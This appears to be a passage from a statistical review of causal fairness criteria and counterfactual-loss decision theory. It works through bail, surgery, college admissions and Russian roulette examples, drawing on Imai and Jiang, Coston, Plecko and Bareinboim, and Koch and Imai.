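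Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They define four effects on outcomes at a given point in a trial:

| Effect | Outcomes when the decision-maker has had advice | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Global | In every case so far | Never |
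| Immediate | For the first time now | Never |
| Habituation | In every case so far | For the first time now |
| Skilling | In every case until now, but not in this one | Never |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If advice prevents three deaths per 100 patients when doctors first use it, but growing reliance on it later adds four, the global effect is one extra death per 100 patients. A hospital that measured only the first week would adopt harmful advice. The skilling effect is the change in how well doctors decide once the advice is gone, for example during a computer failure. They might do better than before because they learned from it, or worse because they stopped practising their own judgement.

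Randomising individual cases, as in Dane County, mixes these effects because every decision-maker soon has a history of cases with and without advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates when decision-makers come to trust the advice too much, tire of alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn how far to rely on the advice.

They propose assigning decision-makers, instead of cases, to groups. Some would always have advice, some would never have it, some would start at different times and some would lose it at different times. For example, comparing decision-makers who have just started getting advice with those who have had it from the beginning gives the habituation effect. The design removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise. It also needs enough decision-makers to fill all the groups, which a single county court may not have.

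## Comparing how groups are treated

Suppose a judge detains 50 per cent of the arrestees in one racial group and 44 per cent in another. The judge may be harsher with the first group, or its members may be more likely to offend. Several definitions of fairness are meant to separate these explanations, and they differ mainly in which people count as comparable.

Imai and Jiang show how much this choice matters with two invented groups of 500 arrestees. The table adds Group B to Group A, whose strata appeared earlier, and gives the number detained in each stratum.

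| Stratum | Group A | Group B | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% in both |
| Caused | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% in both |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% in both |
| Never | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% in both |
| Total | 250 of 500 | 220 of 500 | 50% and 44% |

### Criteria based on recorded outcomes

The court does not know anyone's stratum. Its records contain only these totals:

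| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, new crime | 150 | 100 |
| Detained, no new crime | 100 | 120 |
| Released, new crime | 100 | 100 |
| Released, no new crime | 150 | 180 |

Let A be a protected attribute such as race or sex. Three common criteria use only A, D and Y:

- Equal decision rates, also called overall or demographic parity: Pr(D = 1 | A) is the same in every group. Here the rates are 50 and 44 per cent.
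- Equal outcome rates given the decision, which Imai and Jiang call calibration: Pr(Y = 1 | D, A) is the same in every group. Among detained arrestees, 60 per cent of Group A and 45 per cent of Group B committed a new crime. Among released arrestees, the figures are 40 and 36 per cent.
- Equal decision rates given the outcome, which they call accuracy: Pr(D = 1 | Y, A) is the same in every group. Among people who committed a new crime, the judge had detained 60 per cent of Group A and 50 per cent of Group B. Among those who did not, the judge had detained 40 per cent of each.

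The judge fails all three criteria. No judge could meet all of them when the groups' recorded crime rates differ, as they do here (50 and 40 per cent). The first two criteria together imply equal rates, because two groups with the same detention rate, the same crime rate among detained people and the same crime rate among released people must have the same crime rate overall.

### Criteria based on potential outcomes

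Coston and colleagues replace Y with Y(0) in the criteria that involve an outcome. They apply these criteria to a model's flags, but the criteria can also be applied to decisions. The Y(0) version of the third criterion, called counterfactual equalized odds, requires Pr(D = 1 | Y(0), A) to be the same in every group. It compares people who would behave the same way if released.

Imai and Jiang go one step further and compare people who would behave in the same way under both decisions. Their criterion, principal fairness, requires

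Pr(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1))

This means that the groups have equal detention rates within each of the four strata. The judge in the example meets this criterion exactly but fails the one based on Y(0).

| People compared | Detained in Group A | Detained in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 44% |
| Committed a recorded new crime | 60% | 50% |
| No recorded new crime | 40% | 40% |
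| Would offend if released | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| Would not offend if released | 28.6% | 25% |
| Same stratum | Equal | Equal |

Every gap in the table comes from the groups' different mixes of strata. Preventable and caused cases together make up 40 per cent of each group, and the judge detains half of them. Always cases make up 30 per cent of Group A and 20 per cent of Group B, while never cases make up 30 per cent of Group A and 40 per cent of Group B. The judge detains always cases at a rate 60 percentage points higher than never cases, so having 10 percentage points more always cases and 10 fewer never cases raises Group A's detention rate 6 points above Group B's.

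People who would offend if released are either always or preventable cases. Always cases make up 52 per cent of these people in Group A (150 of 290) and 38 per cent in Group B (100 of 260). The judge detains 80 per cent of always cases and 50 per cent of preventable ones, so the detention rate among people who would offend if released is higher in Group A.

The gap among people with a recorded new crime also arises because the decision helps determine who is in this category. A preventable case commits a new crime only if released, so every preventable case in the category has D = 0. Preventable cases make up 28 per cent of the category in Group A and 40 per cent in Group B, which lowers Group B's detention rate. The equal rates among people with no recorded crime are a coincidence. Group B has proportionally more never cases there, whom the judge rarely detains, but this is offset by its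 smaller share of caused cases, who appear there only if released.

Principal fairness depends on the outcome chosen. A judge could treat both groups alike within the strata defined by new crime but unequally within those defined by failure to appear in court. Principal fairness also compares groups, so it doesn't guarantee fairness to each person. A judge who detained a fifth of the never cases in each group by drawing lots would still satisfy it. In the Dane County trial, Imai and colleagues measured unfairness as the largest gap between groups within a stratum, then compared that gap with and without the advice.

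### When one criterion implies another

Imai and Jiang prove that principal fairness implies all three recorded-outcome criteria if every group has the same distribution of strata. If two groups have the same mix of strata and the same detention rate within each stratum, they also have the same share of people in every cell of the court's records, so any criterion computed from those records gives equal results for both groups.

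The reverse also requires monotonicity. Suppose a third group has the same strata as Group A, but the judge detains 110 of its always cases, 40 of its caused cases, 80 of its preventable cases and 20 of its never cases. Its records would be identical to Group A's, with 150, 100, 100 and 150 people in the four cells. All three recorded-outcome criteria would hold, even though the judge detains 13 per cent of never cases in one group and 20 per cent in the other. Monotonicity rules out caused cases, and without them such offsetting differences are impossible, so principal fairness is equivalent to the three criteria together.

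Principal fairness also implies equal decision rates given Y(0) under a weaker condition, which is that both groups have the same distribution of Y(1) among people with the same Y(0). This condition holds if nobody can offend while detained. It fails in the example because 52 per cent of the people in Group A who would offend if released would also offend if detained, compared with 38 per cent in Group B.

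Coston and colleagues ask when equality on recorded outcomes carries over to Y(0). In the simplest case, two groups have the same recorded rate of the bad outcome, and we want to know whether they also have the same baseline risk. The two rates are related by

Pr(Y(0) = 1 | A) = Pr(Y = 1 | A) + Pr(preventable, D = 1 | A) − Pr(caused, D = 1 | A)

Two groups with the same recorded rate of bad outcomes have the same baseline risk, meaning the risk without the intervention, only if the intervention changed the rate by the same amount in both. Suppose 20 per cent of families in each group have a recorded re-referral. If investigations prevented re-referral for 10 per cent of all families in the first group and 2 per cent in the second, and caused no re-referrals, the baseline risks are 30 and 22 per cent.

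Coston and colleagues derive an exact balance condition of this kind for base rates, for precision and for error rates, but see little reason to expect the terms to balance in practice. The condition for base rates holds, for example, if interventions are equally common in both groups at each value of Y(0), and the decision and Y(1) are jointly independent of group. Coston and colleagues cite research suggesting that, in child welfare and criminal justice, some racial groups are more likely than others to receive interventions even at the same true risk. The condition would also fail if an intervention worked better for one group.

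### A correction that created a gap

Many software tools adjust a model or its training data until a criterion based on recorded outcomes holds. Coston and colleagues tested two such methods on their simulated cases, in which both groups had the same baseline risk but group 1 was more likely to receive a helpful treatment.

The first method, reweighing, counts some training cases more than others so that the bad outcome is equally common in each group. Treatment had prevented more bad outcomes in group 1, so reweighing gave extra weight to the bad outcomes that remained there. This made the recorded rates equal but the baseline rates unequal, so a model trained on the adjusted data would learn a difference in risk that did not exist.

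The second method changes a model's scores to equalise its errors across groups. Coston and colleagues started with their baseline-risk model and measured errors using each person's score, s. The miss rate is the average of 1 − s among people with the bad outcome, and the false-alarm rate is the average of s among people without it.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction: miss rate on Y | 0.56 | 0.58 |
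| Before correction: miss rate on Y(0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Before correction: false-alarm rate on Y(0) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After correction: miss rate on Y | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| After correction: miss rate on Y(0) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| After correction: false-alarm rate on Y(0) | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The correction removed a gap of 0.02 on recorded outcomes and created a gap of 0.06 on baseline outcomes. It also raised the miss rate for everybody. Group 0, whose members were already less likely to receive the treatment, fared worse. If doctors used the corrected scores to decide whom to treat, they would overlook more people in group 0 who needed help.

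The simulation used a very effective treatment and a large difference in who received it. A weaker treatment would make the possible error smaller. The researchers did not repeat the test on the Allegheny County data because the base rates and error rates there were already balanced by race.

### Imagining a different race or sex

Other criteria consider a hypothetical change in a person's group instead of a change in the decision. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that an arrestee would receive the same decision if they belonged to another group. Imai and Jiang discuss a version that requires Pr(D(a) = 1) to be the same for every a, where D(a) is the decision a person would receive with attribute a.

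It is often unclear what changing someone's race would involve. It could mean changing only how a judge perceives the person, or changing the person's parents, schooling and neighbourhood too. Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation" expresses the worry that an effect has no clear meaning unless we can describe the action that produces it. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by studying perceptions, for example by changing the name on a job application. Principal fairness also avoids it, because the action it considers is detaining or releasing someone, which a judge can do.

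Coston and colleagues object that counterfactual fairness can withhold help from people whom discrimination has harmed. They imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If she had been a boy, she might not have needed a tutor, so treating her as that boy would deny her the tutor she needs. A criterion based on Y(0) compares her with other students who would fail without a tutor.

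An example from Imai and Jiang shows that neither criterion implies the other. Each arrestee has a score between 0 and 1. Members of group 1 tend to have higher scores, but the score is unrelated to an arrestee's stratum, and changing an arrestee's group would not change their score.

| Rule | Detained in group 0 | Detained in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone scoring at least 0.4 | 36% | 84% |
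| Detain at 0.4 in group 0 and at 0.8 in group 1 | 36% | 36% |

The first rule satisfies counterfactual fairness, because nobody's decision would change with their group. It violates principal fairness, because it detains a far larger share of group 1 in every stratum. The second rule detains both groups at equal rates in every stratum, but anyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.8 would receive a different decision if they were in the other group.

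The first rule also bears on a dispute about whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal decision rates. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) accepts a 2023 argument by Rosenblatt and Witter that it is. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* (2024) rejects the equivalence, showing that the relationship depends on the causal structure and that equal decision rates do not in general produce counterfactual fairness. Under the first rule, group has no effect on the decision, yet the detention rates are 36 and 84 per cent, so counterfactual fairness does not guarantee equal decision rates either.

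Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, combine counterfactual fairness with principal strata. They argue that a college should not treat an applicant differently because of a leg disability, but that a coach choosing runners may reasonably consider it. Their criterion therefore requires counterfactual fairness only for people whose protected attribute does not affect their outcome. These strata depend on how the outcome would change with the attribute, rather than with the decision as in Imai and Jiang's strata.

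This gives a reason to protect an attribute in one setting and not in another. But it still requires researchers to imagine changing the attribute, and nobody can observe whether a disability affected a particular person's outcome. Li and colleagues therefore derive bounds on how far an algorithm departs from the criterion, and a way to correct its decisions while changing as few as possible.

### Strata that nobody can see

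The same difficulty affects principal fairness. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) proves that without an assumption such as monotonicity, even unlimited experimental data cannot in general determine whether decisions meet this criterion.

Let m₀(A) and m₁(A) be the crime rates in a group if the judge released everyone or detained everyone. Imai and Jiang show that, under monotonicity, the detention rates within the strata are

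always: Pr(D = 1, Y = 1 | A) / m₁(A)

preventable: [m₀(A) − Pr(Y = 1 | A)] / [m₀(A) − m₁(A)]

never: 1 − Pr(D = 0, Y = 0 | A) / [1 − m₀(A)]

Groups A and B contain caused cases, so monotonicity is false for both. We can calculate what an analyst who knows m₀ and m₁ from a trial would conclude by assuming monotonicity anyway.

| Stratum | Estimate for Group A | Estimate for Group B | True rate in both |
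|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 71% | 71% | 80% |
| Preventable | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Never | 29% | 25% | 20% |

The analyst would get some of the rates wrong and find a small false gap among never cases. The gap is small because the errors are similar in both groups. If detention caused many more crimes in one group than in the other, the false gap could be larger, or a real one could disappear.

Imai and Jiang suggest repeating the analysis with different values of ξ, the number of caused cases for each preventable case. Monotonicity means ξ = 0. For any assumed value below 1, the share of preventable cases is (m₀ − m₁)/(1 − ξ). The true ξ in Group A is 60/140, or 0.43, which gives the correct share of 0.16/0.57 = 28 per cent. An analyst would not know this value, but could report whether a gap between groups remains across a plausible range of values. Researchers can also calculate the full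 range of values consistent with the data, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does for criteria that involve changing a protected attribute.

Plecko and Bareinboim have a second objection, which would apply even if we knew the size of every stratum. They imagine surgeons who know each cancer patient's sex and how severe the illness is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among patients of either sex with a given severity, surgery saves a share equal to a third of that severity, and it never kills anyone. The surgeons operate on everyone with a severity above 0.5. Among patients whom surgery would save, 7/8 of the men but only half of the women get an operation.

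The rule treats men and women of equal severity alike, but the men in this example are usually more ill. Among the patients whom surgery would save, the men therefore tend to be far above the cut-off, while more of the women are below it. Surgeons cannot tell which of the less severely ill women they would save.

They could satisfy principal fairness by using different cut-offs. In this model, operating on men above 0.65 and women above 0.35 uses the same number of operations and reaches 72 per cent of the patients in each group whom surgery would save. However, among 100 men and 100 women, it saves about 24 lives instead of 25. Some would accept that loss for equal treatment of patients with the same need, while others would refuse to turn away a sicker man for a woman less likely to benefit.

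Plecko and Bareinboim propose benefit fairness instead, which requires equal treatment rates across groups among people with the same estimated benefit. A hospital can achieve this by treating patients in order of estimated benefit and drawing lots at the cut-off, and no other rule based on the same information would save more lives. The hospital only has to estimate the average effect for each kind of patient, so it does not have to assume monotonicity.

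The researchers tested this approach on the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. At every level of estimated benefit, doctors were less likely to put women on a ventilator than men. The overall gap was about 2.2 percentage points. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit would have reduced it to 0.9 points, with the remaining gap mainly due to men being more severely ill. These figures assume that the records include everything that guided the doctors' choices. The researchers measured benefit by blood oxygen over a few hours, not by survival.

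Another objection to principal fairness, made in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021), is that it requires equality in strata that may be irrelevant to fairness. Kallus and Zhou, whose work Imai and Jiang discuss, use only two categories: people who would benefit from the intervention and everyone else. But combining strata makes the decision rates depend again on each group's mix of strata. In the bail example, the judge detains half of the preventable cases in both groups. Among everyone else, the judge detains 50 per cent in Group A but 41 per cent in Group B, because Group B has more never cases.

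### When the strata reflect past injustice

Principal fairness allows a higher detention rate for Group A because more of its members are always cases. If discrimination by employers and landlords caused this difference, the criterion lets the effects of that discrimination carry over into the judge's decisions. Imai and Jiang acknowledge this. They assume that race does not in itself make anyone more dangerous, but discrimination can affect people's circumstances, which can then affect how they would behave.

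The seriousness of this problem depends partly on whether the decision helps or burdens the person. The girl whose teachers neglected her has a higher baseline risk, so a rule based on that risk gives her a tutor. An arrestee whom employers rejected because of race may also have a higher baseline risk, but the same kind of rule is more likely to jail them.

One response is to compare people who share the same history. Let W include historical conditions, the parents' circumstances and the arrestee's own experiences. If the strata are independent of race given W, then principal fairness at each value of W implies that all three recorded-outcome criteria, and the one based on Y(0), also hold at that value. The apparent conflict between the criteria then disappears, but finding and measuring everything that belongs in W is very hard.

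Imai and Jiang also warn against treating this result as a reason to condition on W, because some components of W may be proxies for race. Suppose 90 per cent of one group's never cases live in the north of a city and 90 per cent of another group's live in the south. A judge detains 60 per cent of never cases from the north and 20 per cent from the south, whatever their race. The judge passes the test within each part of the city, yet detains 56 per cent of never cases in the first group and 24 per cent in the second. Reporting the rates both with and without adjusting for location would reveal this gap.

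Plecko and Bareinboim offer two ways to adjust for a difference in benefit that decision-makers consider unfair. In their surgery example, 75 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women have the operation, and the surgeons learn that women are less ill because regular screening finds their cancers earlier. The surgeons could estimate each woman's benefit as if she had been diagnosed as late as a man, which makes the two rates equal. Or they could keep the real benefits and limit the gap between the rates to, say, 20 points, which gives rates of about 60 and 40 per cent. Calling this difference unfair to women is odd, since screening is the reason they need fewer operations. Adjusting makes more sense when one group benefits less because of earlier neglect.

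### What enforcing a criterion can cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate an institution that builds these criteria into its decisions, using 100,000 college applicants, some from a group with fewer educational opportunities. Admissions officers want more graduates and more students from this group, but disagree about how much each aim matters. For every causal criterion tested in the simulation, including principal fairness, some other policy would admit more students from this group and produce more graduates than the policy built on the criterion.

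The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, this is true for almost every possible population for principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and equal decision rates given one potential outcome. The best policies in their setting rank applicants within each group and admit those above that group's cut-off. Once one group's cut-off is set, requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted determines the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. The criterion also requires equal rates among those who would not graduate, and the same two cut-offs would satisfy that only by coincidence.

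In the simulation, counterfactual fairness forces the college to admit students by lottery. The college sees only race and a test score, and an applicant of another race could have had any score. Each applicant's chance of admission must therefore equal the average chance across all the scores they could have had if they were of another race. For the applicants with the highest chance, this is possible only if everybody has the same chance.

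The proof assumes that people care only about who gets in and how well they do. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to treat equally dangerous arrestees differently because of race might accept a worse average result to prevent it. The result also concerns using a criterion to design a policy, which is a stronger use than checking existing decisions. A court that found it detained 40 per cent of never cases in one group and 20 per cent in another would have good reason to investigate, even if it did not want to make the rates exactly equal.

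## Choosing a decision rule when unrealised outcomes may count

A decision rule turns what a doctor or judge knows about a person into a decision. People usually choose a rule by giving each possible result a loss, a number for how bad it would be, and picking the rule with the lowest average loss. Two patients who took a drug and died then count the same, even if the drug killed one and failed to save the other. Some statisticians want a rule that treats these deaths differently, while others object that such a rule would let more people die.

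### The standard rule

Let a death count as a loss of 1, and let c be the cost of treatment on the same scale. The standard loss is Y(D) + cD, which depends only on the decision and the outcome that follows it. If m₀(X) and m₁(X) are the death rates without and with treatment among people with characteristics X, the average loss is m₀(X) without treatment and m₁(X) + c with it. The best rule is therefore to treat when

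m₀(X) − m₁(X) > c

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives the example of a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 21 to 49 per cent for a certain kind of patient. If the treatment costs nothing, doctors should treat every such patient, and no other rule based on the same information would lead to more recoveries. The rule requires only the average outcome under each option, which a randomised trial can supply.

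### Two reasons to count the other outcome

A counterfactual loss also depends on what would have happened under the options not chosen. One reason to use it is the medical principle "do no harm". *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) expresses this principle by counting it as worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Suppose a death caused by the decision counts k times as much as any other.

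| Stratum | Loss without treatment | Loss with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | c |
| Always | 1 | 1 + c |
| Preventable | 1 | c |
| Caused | 0 | k + c |

Treatment then lowers the average loss when

Pr(preventable) > k · Pr(caused) + c

With k = 1 this is the standard rule, because the preventable share minus the caused share equals m₀ − m₁. With k = 2 and no cost, a drug that saves one patient in ten and kills nobody is worth using, but one that saves three in ten and kills two in ten is not.

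The other motive is regret over needless intervention. Under a standard loss, a detained arrestee who commits no crime counts the same whether detention prevented a crime or the arrestee would not have committed one if released. A judge might think it much worse to jail the harmless person, and a counterfactual loss can add a penalty for doing so.

### Which losses the data can evaluate

The difficulty is that nobody observes the strata. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out exactly which counterfactual losses avoid this problem. They call a loss additive if it has the form

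L(d; y₀, y₁) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + v(y₀, y₁)

Here d is the decision, and y₀ and y₁ are the person's two potential outcomes. Each w term may depend on the decision but involves only one potential outcome. The v term may combine both outcomes in any way but must not depend on the decision.

Koch and Imai assume consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap, so the records give the average of each potential outcome for each kind of person. They prove that the records then determine the difference in expected loss between any two rules if and only if the loss is additive. The records determine the expected loss of a single rule only if the loss can also be written without the v term.

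One direction of the proof uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each w term therefore requires only the distribution of one potential outcome, and the v term cancels when we compare two rules.

Two invented towns show why trial data may not be enough to choose a treatment when the loss is not additive. In East, half the patients are "always" cases and half are "never" cases. In West, half are preventable cases and half are caused cases. The death rate is 50 per cent in both towns, with or without treatment, so even an enormous trial could not tell them apart. With k = 2 and no treatment cost, treatment does not change the loss in East. In West, treating 100 patients saves 50 and kills 50, which raises the total loss by 50. The data therefore cannot show whether treatment raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. With two options and a yes-or-no outcome, a loss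 is additive only if treatment changes the total loss by the same amount for one "always" and one "never" case as for one preventable and one caused case. For the "do no harm" loss, this requires k = 1.

The theorem concerns losses that work for every possible population. Monotonicity restricts which populations are possible, and Koch and Imai show that with a yes-or-no outcome it makes every counterfactual loss additive. But if monotonicity means that treatment never causes a death, the "do no harm" penalty never applies.

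### With two options, regret adds nothing new

An additive loss may seem to be a useful compromise, since it takes unrealised outcomes into account and the data can still evaluate it. With only two options, however, it always ranks decision rules in the same order as some standard loss. To see this, define

s(0, y₀) = w₀(0, y₀) − w₀(1, y₀)

s(1, y₁) = w₁(1, y₁) − w₁(0, y₁)

Each line involves only the decision and the outcome that follows it, so s is a standard loss. For D = 0, adding and subtracting w₀(1, y₀) gives

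L(0; y₀, y₁) = s(0, y₀) + [w₀(1, y₀) + w₁(0, y₁) + v(y₀, y₁)]

For D = 1, adding and subtracting w₁(0, y₁) gives

L(1; y₀, y₁) = s(1, y₁) + [w₀(1, y₀) + w₁(0, y₁) + v(y₀, y₁)]

The bracketed term is the same in both lines. It adds the same amount to every rule's expected loss, so L and s rank the rules identically.

The comparison of error rates in the Dane County trial is an example. Its loss includes needless cash bail, which depends on an unrealised outcome, but the scores that replace this loss depend only on what happened. Similarly, a judge who regrets needless detention can reach the same decisions by giving credit for each harmless release instead.

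"Do no harm" cannot be translated in this way. With two options, any loss that we can evaluate from the data without further assumptions leads to the same choices as a standard loss. A doctor who sets k above 1 therefore needs either an assumption about the strata or a way to decide without knowing them.

### Why a third option matters

Koch and Imai show that additive losses can do more when there are at least three options. In their example, a judge can release an arrestee outright, release the arrestee under supervision, or detain the arrestee, which prevents all crime. A crime has a loss of 1, supervision costs 0.03 and detention costs 0.3. The arrestees fall into four groups:

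- 20 per cent would commit no crime under any option.
- 25 per cent would offend only if released outright.
- 20 per cent would offend only under supervision.
- 35 per cent would offend unless detained.

The crime rates are therefore 60 per cent under release, 55 per cent under supervision and zero under detention.

The judge also regrets any decision harsher than necessary. Detention adds r to the loss if the person would have been harmless when released, and another r if harmless under supervision. Supervision adds r/10 if the person would have been harmless when released. Since 40 per cent would be harmless if released and 45 per cent if supervised, the average losses are 0.60 for release, 0.58 + 0.04r for supervision and 0.30 + 0.85r for detention.

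| Option | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Supervision | 0.58 | 0.596 | 0.604 |
| Detention | 0.30 | 0.640 | 0.810 |

As r grows, the best choice changes from detention to supervision and then to release. A standard loss could also produce these choices if it assigned a larger loss to detention. Comparing places shows how the two differ.

A hypothetical second county has the same crime rates under release and detention as the first, but supervision works much better there, and only 15 per cent of supervised arrestees offend. With r = 0.3, detention has a loss of 0.555 in the first county, which is lower than the loss for release. In the second county, detention has a loss of 0.675, which is higher than the loss for release, because supervision would have been enough for 85 per cent of the people detained. No standard loss can reverse the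 order of release and detention in this way, because the outcomes of both are the same in the two counties.

The judge might also want to add a penalty p when release leads to a crime that supervision would have prevented, or vice versa. This penalty depends on two potential outcomes jointly, so it is not additive. Here 20 per cent would offend under supervision but not if released outright, but the crime rates of 60 and 55 per cent are consistent with any share from 0 to 40 per cent. With r = 0.5 and p = 1, supervision therefore has a loss between 0.60 and 1.00, while detention has a loss of 0.725, so the judge cannot tell from the data which is better.

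### Deciding with bounds

Ben-Michael and colleagues keep the "do no harm" loss, although they can calculate only a range for it. Suppose 30 per cent of a group would die without a free treatment and 18 per cent would die with it. The share who would die only if treated could be anything from 0 to 18 per cent. With k = 2, a death caused by treatment counts twice as much as a death prevented. The net benefit of treatment is then 12 percentage points minus the share who would die only if treated, so it lies between −6 and +12 points.

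A cautious decision-maker can choose a rule by its worst case, which depends on the benchmark the rule is compared with. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider three benchmarks: treating nobody, treating everybody, and an ideal rule chosen with knowledge of the share of patients in each stratum. For each benchmark, they look for the rule whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

In the example, treating the group could turn out 6 points worse than leaving it alone, so a doctor who compares against treating nobody does not treat. A doctor who compares against treating everybody does treat, since withholding treatment could be 12 points worse. Against the ideal rule, treating risks a shortfall of 6 points and not treating risks 12, so the doctor treats. The benchmark determines how far treatment must lower the death rate from 30 per cent before the doctor uses it:

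| Benchmark | Death rate needed with treatment |
|---|---|
| Treating everybody | Below 30% |
| The ideal rule | 20% or less |
| Treating nobody | 15% or less |

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. Their data covered 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. After adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics, they estimated that it raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The procedure could still help some patients by leading doctors to the right treatment.

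They first looked for simple rules based on a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and on whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. When caused and unprevented deaths counted equally, the rule recommended the procedure only for patients without such an order whose chance of survival was below 50 per cent. This cut-off fell as caused deaths counted more, and when the benchmark was treating nobody, it fell until no patients qualified. When caused deaths counted half as much as unprevented ones and the benchmark was treating everybody, almost all patients without an order qualified, as did most patients with one. Rules that used the ideal benchmark changed less.

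The researchers then built decision trees from ten clinical variables and calculated the largest share of patients each tree might harm or fail to help. A tree that almost never recommended the procedure might fail to help up to 25 per cent of patients, while one that recommended it for almost everyone might harm up to 30 per cent. The tree built by weighting both kinds of death equally might harm up to 6 per cent and fail to help more than 18 per cent. It also had lower expected mortality than the trees at either extreme, so a hospital that chose a very cautious tree would expect more deaths overall.

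These percentages are upper limits, and the true figures could be much lower. They also assume unconfoundedness. If doctors used the procedure on patients who looked sicker than they did in their records, it may be less dangerous than it appears in the data.

### The case against using both potential outcomes

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference does not need potential outcomes, because ordinary decision theory can use the probability of each outcome under each action instead. Dawid and Senn apply this view to proposals by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, whose approach they call "dangerously misguided". Mueller and Pearl want doctors to consider both the probability that a treatment benefits a patient and the probability that it harms the patient.

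Their simplest objection is that when treatment has no cost, the standard rule gives the most recoveries possible from the available information, so fewer patients recover on average whenever another rule reaches a different decision. In the example with recovery rates of 49 per cent with treatment and 21 per cent without, the treatment benefits between 28 and 49 per cent of patients and harms between 0 and 21 per cent. If a doctor withheld it for fear of the harm, 28 fewer patients in every 100 would recover.

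Dawid and Senn also compare the strata to a test result the doctor does not have. If a patient's blood type affects recovery but is unknown, the doctor has to average over the possible blood types, which gives back the overall recovery rates. Averaging over the possible strata does the same. This argument is correct for a standard loss. But for a "do no harm" loss, the average depends on how many patients are in each stratum, so the argument works only if we already agree that the realised outcome is all that counts.

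Mueller and Pearl suggest narrowing the ranges by combining a trial with records of ordinary care, where patients or their doctors choose the treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients would choose the treatment above, and that in ordinary care 70 per cent of those who choose it recover, compared with 42 per cent of those who decline it. Since 49 per cent of treated patients in the trial recovered, only 28 per cent of the decliners would recover if treated. Treatment therefore harms at least 14 per cent of the decliners, or 7 per cent of all patients, although the trial alone could not rule out the possibility that it harms no one.

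Doctors can also use this discovery under the standard rule if they ask patients what they would choose. Treating only the patients who want the treatment gives a recovery rate of (70 + 42)/2 = 56 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if everybody gets it. Under the standard rule, doctors should still treat a patient whose preference is unknown. Dawid and Senn add that the method needs strong assumptions, which they think almost never hold in practice.

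Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud raised further objections in *Perspectives on "Harm" in Personalized Medicine* (2023). According to Koch, Imai and Strzalecki in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Sarvet and Stensrud argued that we have no direct evidence that principal strata exist, so using them to set policy forces people to conform to an "unverifiable metaphysics". Mueller and Pearl replied to Sarvet and Stensrud in the same journal, and Koch and colleagues cite the reply for a medical example in which a decision-maker could reasonably give extra weight to harm.

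### Russian roulette

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil (2025) offered a more vivid challenge, which Koch and colleagues retell. Someone has to play Russian roulette and can choose a 1/6 or a 1/7 chance of dying, as if choosing between a six-chamber and a seven-chamber revolver, each holding one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is obviously the better choice.

Now suppose the player uses a counterfactual payoff. Choosing the six-chamber gun earns 1 point if the player survives but would have died with the seven-chamber gun. Choosing the seven-chamber gun earns half a point if the player survives but would have died with the six-chamber gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the two potential outcomes are independent, so knowing whether the player would die with one gun doesn't help predict whether they would die with the other.

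| Potential outcomes | Probability | Points for six chambers | Points for seven chambers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive with either gun | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 | 0 |
| Survive only with six chambers | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | 1 | 0 |
| Survive only with seven chambers | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Die with either gun | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 | 0 |

The expected advantage of the seven-chamber gun is

0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21

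The player should therefore pick the more dangerous gun, according to this payoff.

The result depends on the independence assumption. Let q be the probability of surviving only with the six-chamber gun, which we could not learn from any number of games. The probability of surviving only with the seven-chamber gun is q + 1/42, because the death rates differ by 1/42. The advantage of the seven-chamber gun is then 0.5(q + 1/42) − q = 1/84 − q/2, which is positive if q is below 1/42 and negative if q is above it. Independence gives q = 5/42, so the advantage is negative. If everyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber gun, q is zero and the advantage is positive.

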